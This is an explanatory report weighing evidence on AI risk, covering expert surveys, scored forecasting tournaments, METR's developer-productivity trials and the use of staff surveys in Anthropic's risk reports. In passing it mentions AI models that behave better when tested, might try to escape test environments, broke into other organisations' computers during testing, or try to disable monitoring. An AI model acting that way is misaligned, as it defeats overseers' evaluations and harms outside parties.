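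### Disasters as evidence

Safety engineers have far more real accidents to learn from than alignment researchers do. But Kroll and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone wrong. They found rushed work before Chernobyl and a culture of hiding bad news before the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Many other organisations rush and hide bad news without causing a disaster. To find out how much these habits matter, researchers would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that didn't.

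Research on organisations with unusually good safety records finds that they tend to value maintenance, investigate small irregularities, and have people check one another's work. But copying these practices may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues say that appointing an official critic does little good if the others treat the criticism as a formality, and that a warning may achieve nothing unless managers have agreed in advance to act on it.

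The larger weakness is that Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" and about inventions that don't yet exist. They think such questions distract from the way risk arises in real systems. But safety engineers often learn how to prevent accidents by studying earlier ones, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Alignment researchers also have a good reply to the claim that AI isn't especially new. An AI model, unlike a valve, may behave better when it is being tested. Navaie says that engineers of aircraft and reactors largely don't have this problem. But they know how to limit the damage when they can't trust a part, for instance by adding a separate barrier that the part can't affect. Alignment researchers and these engineers therefore have a lot to teach each other about a system that might try to escape its test environment.

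### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure whether people who study AI's dangers learn from one another. They compared safety researchers, who work on problems such as control and deception, with ethics researchers, who work on problems such as bias and accountability. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers in the collection were within one group.

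The figure seems to leave out half of the authors, so it may overstate the divide. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. For each collaboration between the two groups, there were therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83%, were within a group. This arithmetic works only if the calculation covers just safety and ethics researchers.

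Yet 51% of these authors belonged to neither group, because their papers contained keywords from both. Some may have counted as mixed because of a single stray word. Others had worked on both subjects, as Roytburg and Miller want more people to do.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that links between safety and ethics researchers depend on very few people, but most of this concentration arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two groups, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

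The share of pairs of researchers who are connected through co-authors is better evidence of a divide. Among pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The two groups do keep somewhat apart, but the study doesn't measure whether they read each other's work, which they can do without writing papers together.

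### Studying people

Social scientists' main weakness is that they often lack evidence about the systems in question. Studies of how AI affects people take time, and companies keep replacing their models. In their survey, Bo and colleagues asked researchers about research with human participants, and they interviewed 17 of the respondents. People in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants.

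One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. A third wanted to be "accepted as a theoretical researcher" and feared that colleagues would see studying people as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks and more capable AI planned to slip social questions into a thesis that still looked technical. So young researchers may avoid learning about people because it could harm their careers, even if they think the subject matters.

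Technical researchers valued studies of people less than researchers who study AI and society together did. But Bo and colleagues' estimates suggest that, for serious risks that already exist, technical researchers still thought such studies more useful than methods without human participants, though their preference was only a little over half as strong as the other group's. Both groups may value these studies more than AI researchers in general do, since everyone in both groups had chosen to work on safety or ethics.

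Some of the technical researchers' doubts were reasonable. Interviewees from several disciplines complained about badly designed experiments and studies that claimed to measure "trust in AI" without defining it properly. Other doubts came from unfamiliarity. One technical researcher thought interview evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a colleague who studies AI and society said people can learn a lot from ten careful interviews. Ten interviews can reveal a kind of harm that no benchmark tests for, though they can't show how common it is.

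Several interviewees said governments need much better evidence about AI's effects on people. One, who works on policy at a nonprofit, said the necessary studies don't exist yet. So a senator who asks a psychologist, instead of an AI researcher, how chatbots affect teenagers may hear about a small study of a model that its developer has already replaced.

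## How well AI researchers predict AI and its effects

AI researchers predict both what AI systems will be able to do and how those systems will affect society, and someone who is good at the first may be bad at the second. Some of these predictions have dates, so people can check them. Most of the figures that reach the public are survey opinions that nobody has scored for accuracy. A much smaller number come from tournaments, whose organisers later compare the answers with events.

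### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In the third round, in autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

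Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation as well. If event A guarantees event B, then B must be at least as likely as A:

$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

The researchers' answers break this rule, because they put a 50% chance on machines being able to do all tasks by 2047 but a smaller chance on machines being able to do all occupations by then. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted himself. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

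Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Some may also have been thinking about when firms would adopt the machines, though they were told not to. The gap also appeared in AI Impacts' first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which researchers expected the automation of all occupations to take 122 years, against 45 for all tasks.

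A smaller change, to how respondents gave their forecasts, also moved the dates a lot. In 2023, half the respondents saw a list of years and gave a probability for each, while the other half saw probabilities and gave years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

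AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast date for all tasks moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations moved to 2098, still 56 years apart.

The predicted date for all tasks has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 to 2060, then 2047, then 2042. If researchers had been making full use of the evidence, some revisions would probably have moved it later. The pattern suggests they used to expect too little of AI, though three revisions aren't many, and the last two may partly be an overreaction to chatbots.

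### What the extinction figures measure

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction. For the broadest, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. A narrower version covered only disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI. The answers to it should have been lower, but the median was 10% and the average 19.4%, perhaps because the mention of losing control made a disaster easier to imagine.

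In the later survey, the median answer to the broad question rose from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in the answers near the middle can double the median without a similar rise in concern.

People often quote the figure without the wording of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, describes the median view as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* similarly reduces the Delphi study by Saeri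 and colleagues to a single 10% chance of catastrophe, though its experts judged 24 risks separately.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates in two ways how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

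AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, which is a good point. It also replies that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. That point is weaker, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

The results of University College London's survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, seem different, since only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Karanam calls this a "clear corrective" to media hype. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Adding the separate categories for alignment and control, for superintelligent or sentient systems, and for human disempowerment to existential risk brings the total to only about 10%.

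The two surveys agree more than this suggests. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various dangers deserve over the next thirty years. In the latest round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The UCL survey's 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' 10% because the UCL survey asked only for people's main worry. The 10% doesn't show that researchers think about extinction very often.

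### Who answers the surveys

In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers objected to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some required him to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Others noted that AI Impacts had taken money from effective altruist funders, who have also paid for campaigns about AI's existential risks.

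AI Impacts offers fairly good evidence that worried people didn't flood its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%, so the figure doesn't depend on committed activists.

This doesn't account for people like Dietterich. About 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't take part, and if many stayed away because they found the subject silly, the true median could be lower. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a way to explain themselves. Only twelve did, and two of them disliked the effects they expected such research to have. The UCL survey has the same problem, with a response rate of about 4%.

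Survey results also depend heavily on where the experts are recruited. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises an earlier, much-cited poll in which only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on building general intelligence. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that attendees of the one devoted to human-level AI expected faster progress than the others on every question. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

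The AI Impacts survey probably misses many of the people whose warnings caused the alarm in September 2026. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey uses to find researchers.

### Scored forecasts of what AI can do

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 13% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt wrote that that much progress seemed wild to him. A Google system reached 50% in June 2022.

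The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, predicting a score of 57% when the result was about 68%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Most of the forecasters were generalists, not AI researchers, so the contest doesn't show that researchers would have done worse. However, the one AI researcher who commented in advance was surprised by a forecast that turned out to be three years too slow.

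The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, compared the forecasts of 80 experts on nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other dangers with those of 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Months of argument did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about the largest risks.

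| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies in a catastrophe, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The experts in the last row are the AI specialists. The institute's announcement of the tournament, available on Longterm Wiki, describes both groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". By 2025, enough of the short-term questions had resolved for the institute to compare the groups' accuracy. It found no significant difference over all these questions taken together.

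On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It happened in July 2025. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. A common way to score such forecasts is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.84 on this question and the superforecasters 0.95. So the specialists did better, but both would have done much better by tossing a coin.

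That is only one question, and forecasters who are right to call many events unlikely will sometimes score badly. But the tournament's other questions about AI benchmarks had similar results. Overall, the experts gave the results that occurred an average chance of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. This is the best evidence so far that knowing about AI helps people predict its abilities. It also suggests that an AI researcher who says progress will be slow deserves no more trust than one who says it will be fast.

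The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and concluded in 2026 that the median member was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Portfolio notes that the median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. On these questions, the company heads' optimistic forecasts have been more accurate than most of their critics expected.

AI researchers have also overestimated progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Recent underestimates show that specialists can err in the same direction for years, but not that today's boldest forecasts are right.

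The task forecasts in AI Impacts' 2023 survey will give a fuller test as they come due. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. The mathematical forecasts already look far too slow. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey thought there was at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though another quarter put it at 30% or less.

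Researchers can also misjudge how AI will affect their own work. AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, ahead of science, health care and management. Yet programming was among the first occupations AI changed. The preceding survey question was about AI researchers, which may have prompted some of these answers.

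AI researchers are also unreliable judges of one another's views. In the 2023 survey, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, though the answers ranged over many decades. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, including 18 specialists in AI research and policy, about computers with subjective experience. It also asked them to predict their peers' answers, and the AI experts misjudged their colleagues. Such errors matter when a witness tells a senator what "most people in the field" believe. The study was small and its subject odd, though, and most participants probably found that subject unusually important.

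### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

He was right that the technology would improve. Within about a year, Stanford researchers had a system that they said could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44%.

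Yet hospitals want more radiologists than before. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, up 55% since Hinton's remark. American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the specialty was among the best paid in medicine.

Part of the explanation is technical. A model that does well on one hospital's scans often does worse on another's, and most products look for only one or two conditions. The rest concerns radiologists' work and the demand for it. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scan to do, and take legal responsibility for the result. One study found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that, a hospital would need 18% fewer radiologist hours for the same patients, and a 22% rise in the number of patients would use up the time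 saved. Demand for scans has grown a good deal, partly because populations are ageing and scans have become faster and easier to get.

Hinton told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and an AI to interpret most scans together, and expects this to make radiologists more accurate and much more efficient.

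This is a fair account of the technical half of his claim. But his advice to stop training radiologists was a forecast about employment, and it was wrong. Training an American radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so a country that had followed the advice would have had very few new radiologists from 2021 onwards, during a shortage.

Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists can't show that AI researchers in general misjudge AI's effects on jobs, and people remember it because it failed. Machines may still replace radiologists. The case is useful because Hinton was an expert on neural networks, and his mistake was mostly about hospitals. Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs is also an AI expert's prediction about workplaces, and the five-year period it covers ends in 2030.

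### Would other experts do better?

Asking economists or sociologists about society instead may not produce better forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing such experts. He persuaded 284 experts on politics and economics to make tens of thousands of forecasts, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of them.

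Specialists also did no better than well-informed outsiders. Experts on the Soviet Union, for example, were about as accurate in forecasts about Canada as experts on Canada were. Both groups beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so knowledge helped, but it seemed to stop helping at roughly the level of a careful newspaper reader. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worst, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field.

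Tetlock's results are a reason to doubt confident predictions about AI's effects, whether from economists who expect it to change little or AI researchers who expect it to change everything. They also suggest that an AI researcher who reads widely about employment may predict it about as well as a labour economist. But most of Tetlock's questions were about politics, where a few people's decisions can change the outcome, and none was about AI.

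Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran a similar test on social scientists, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They gave 86 teams several years of US data on matters such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts for the coming year. Six months later they held a second round with 120 teams. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, one of which just repeated the historical average. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

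Teams with expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate, as were teams that combined disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. This fits poorly with Tetlock's finding that specialists have no advantage, and it gives some support to putting AI researchers and economists on the same team. The pandemic made that year unusual, but powerful AI would also create unusual conditions.

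Simple models can't safely replace experts here, because they assume that the future will resemble the past. The statistical models in Grossmann's tournament would not have predicted ChatGPT. This assumption doesn't prove a model's forecast wrong, but people who expect AI to break old trends are right that the model's good record comes from periods when the trends held.

Few studies have compared how accurately economists and AI researchers predict AI's effects. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, both groups predicted that AI tools would cut experienced programmers' working time by nearly 40%. Their working time instead rose by 19%. Neither group did better, but they were forecasting AI's effect on one task in early 2025, not on a national economy.

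Whether experts or the public expect more from AI varies between surveys. In 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* found that AI and robotics experts thought fewer occupations were at risk than non-experts did, and expected human-level machines to arrive decades later than non-experts did. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public now expects less progress than experts do on 71% of the questions. For example, experts think generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. Those estimates can be checked in a few years, but some predictions can never be settled. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, and the two groups may have been counting different things as positive.

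The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a way to separate forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its effects on society. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely various harms were if AI progressed at particular speeds. The harms included losses from cybercrime and large economies sliding into authoritarian rule. If a conditional forecast like this turns out to be wrong, it's easier to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or its social effects.

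### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction in this way, and even a quiet decade would tell a senator very little about whom to believe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the second expert looks better, but only by a factor of

$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

A senator who began by finding them equally credible should move from 50% to about 52% in favour of the second.

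Trusting the people who predict smaller events well may not settle how large the risk from AI is. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found little relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end and a few people who answered zero.

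The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found much the same among 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. The third group's answer is the hardest to fault, but it doesn't mean the chance is small, and a government still has to decide what to do. AI Impacts argues that researchers' guesses are worth having because many people had assumed nobody in the field was worried, and the guesses do refute that.

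Some milestones are also too vague to score. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers and defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small and probably unrepresentative. But if specialists can't agree on whether AGI already exists, forecasts of when it will arrive can't be scored clearly.

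Some of the most alarming recent forecasts include dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a group that writes scenarios of AI's future, as saying that an intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. These views are outliers even among the people who fear AI most. By 2028 it should be fairly clear whether Kokotajlo was right. Christiano's forecast will be harder to judge, because a reasonable chance could mean 5% or 40%, and six months without a catastrophe would be consistent with either.

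## Whether working inside an AI company improves judgement

Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano both used to work at OpenAI, and listeners may give their forecasts extra weight for that reason. People inside AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't. But they also have shares, colleagues and contracts that may affect what they believe and what they are willing to say.

### What insiders see

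People inside AI companies know about new models first. On 8 September 2026, eleven days after training began, OpenAI told reporters that it was training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

Insiders also see test results that companies don't publish, and these results can make a danger look smaller as well as larger. When METR, which tests AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in spring 2026, Anthropic gave it private information, including examples of the model's mistakes and internal checks on whether AI was speeding up research. METR found this information meaningfully reassuring, while an outsider with only the published report had less reason to be reassured.

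Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at it in time. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic learned only afterwards that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

People with similar access can also reach different conclusions. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". This is one man's impression, and he was resigning in protest. If he is right, though, two groups who saw much the same kind of evidence viewed it differently, so something else must have influenced at least one of them.

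### What may bend their judgement

Money may influence employees' judgement. Nolan reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI is aiming for more than $1 trillion. An employee whose shares would lose value if a model were delayed has a financial motive to believe the model is safe.

People can be influenced in this way without lying. Executives at both companies hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. They may be right, but this belief also lets them keep building.

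Employees can believe that AI might kill everyone and still keep making it, although some critics say that anyone who really believed this would stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that slowing down alone would be too damaging for any single company. An employee may sincerely think that the race is terrible and that leaving it would only help a less careful rival, but everyone in the race can use the same excuse.

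Contracts affect what people say more than what they believe. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares away, and it dropped the terms. While such terms are in force, the public can't tell whether a former employee is silent because nothing is wrong.

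The balance of opinion within a company can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried about AI. If 200 of the worried employees resign and only 50 of the others do, the worried share falls from 50% to 40%. A journalist who surveyed the staff before and after might conclude that they had seen something reassuring.

At Anthropic, selection may work the other way, because the company attracts people who already worry about AI. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people may be more worried because they know more. But several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they may have hired and promoted people who agreed with them.

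The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Almost all said they had no idea, and most expected few jobs to be left.

Researchers say this in private, which suggests that their public warnings about jobs aren't just marketing. But Sun also describes their communities as very insular. Researchers who hear the same forecast from all their friends may take it for an established fact.

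Safety researchers have interests too. Their grants, jobs and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities would struggle to raise money if it announced that AI had none. But Sun says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which may discourage young researchers from working on safety.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

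METR's trial of AI coding tools, whose results economists and AI researchers forecast so poorly, also tested whether people who use AI can tell how it affects their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers maintain large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve) and had worked on them for an average of five years.

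The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment then determined whether they could use AI for each task. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result and paid them more for accurate answers. The table converts everyone's percentages into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

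| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Even after doing the work, the programmers believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had measurably slowed them down. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because so few people took part, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

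The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take a long time. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe directly because nobody did the same task twice. With AI they spent less time writing code, but more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

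The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. Its participants knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old and had over a million lines of code on average. The tools have also improved a lot since early 2025.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools. Starting in August 2025, it ran a similar experiment with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

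METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. METR concludes that AI probably does speed these programmers up now, but that its data can't show by how much.

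The programmers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially.

In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an attractive display for data that hardly matters.

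METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have lowered them too far. If so, having their mistakes measured helps people judge AI's effects more than long experience of using it does.

None of this tested anyone's judgement about safety. The programmers overestimated AI, but forecasters have mostly underestimated how well it would score on tests, so the trial can't show whether insiders overstate or understate the danger.

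The evidence about programmers is most relevant to safety judgements that require a similar comparison. For example, an engineer who says that a safeguard prevented many attacks has to imagine what would have happened without it, much as the programmers had to imagine working without AI. The evidence is less relevant when an engineer reports that a model tried to disable its monitoring software, because that only requires reading the log correctly.

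### Staff opinion in official safety findings

AI companies use their employees' judgement in system cards, where they report their tests of a new model, and in separate risk reports. An important question in these documents is whether a model can do AI research by itself, because such a model might help build more powerful models faster than people could make them safe.

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models could pass most of the tests it had designed for automated R&D, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

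The most reassuring answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have chosen this answer. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, Anthropic couldn't have told from this question whether the risk was very low or nearly even.

Five participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

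Checking only the worrying answers could bias the result, because nobody would have found out if two of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question. METR adds that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to think this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic told them it was one of the company's main ways of deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

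METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's employees were therefore probably right, but their survey was too weak to show it.

This should have been an easy case for staff judgement, because Anthropic's researchers know what an entry-level AI researcher does. They are much further from their own field when judging weapons. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model didn't cross this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

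To judge that threshold, the company has to know what those specialists know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, says the company uses outside experts and trials as well as automated tests, though its own staff ran most of the evaluations.

Anthropic also treats a model's ability to do AI research as an early sign of what it could do in other sciences. It reasons that a model that can't automate AI research probably can't automate weapons research either. METR thinks this is likely to be correct but wants to see an argument for it. METR couldn't check the idea thoroughly because it lacked expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

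Anthropic has changed its methods since the survey of 16. For its next major model, it polled 130 people on its internal chat system, according to METR. The card for a later model, Opus 4.8, has a section of examples in which the model did worse than human researchers, such as by making things up or ignoring a correction.

Outsiders can examine such examples more easily than an employee's general impression. But the company chooses the examples, and a few failures don't show how often the model succeeds. METR would also like companies to ask managers and people who study productivity, and to let respondents choose any probability.

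### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Nicholas Joseph, who runs the first stage of model training there, wrote in July that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up the company's progress.

Yet its July system card for Opus 5 says the model isn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. It also says AI hasn't yet caused a "dramatic" acceleration of progress, by which Anthropic means roughly a sustained doubling of the pace.

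These claims are compatible. Suppose that Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would have bothered to do otherwise. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading each piece of work, so the 26% also needs an independent check.

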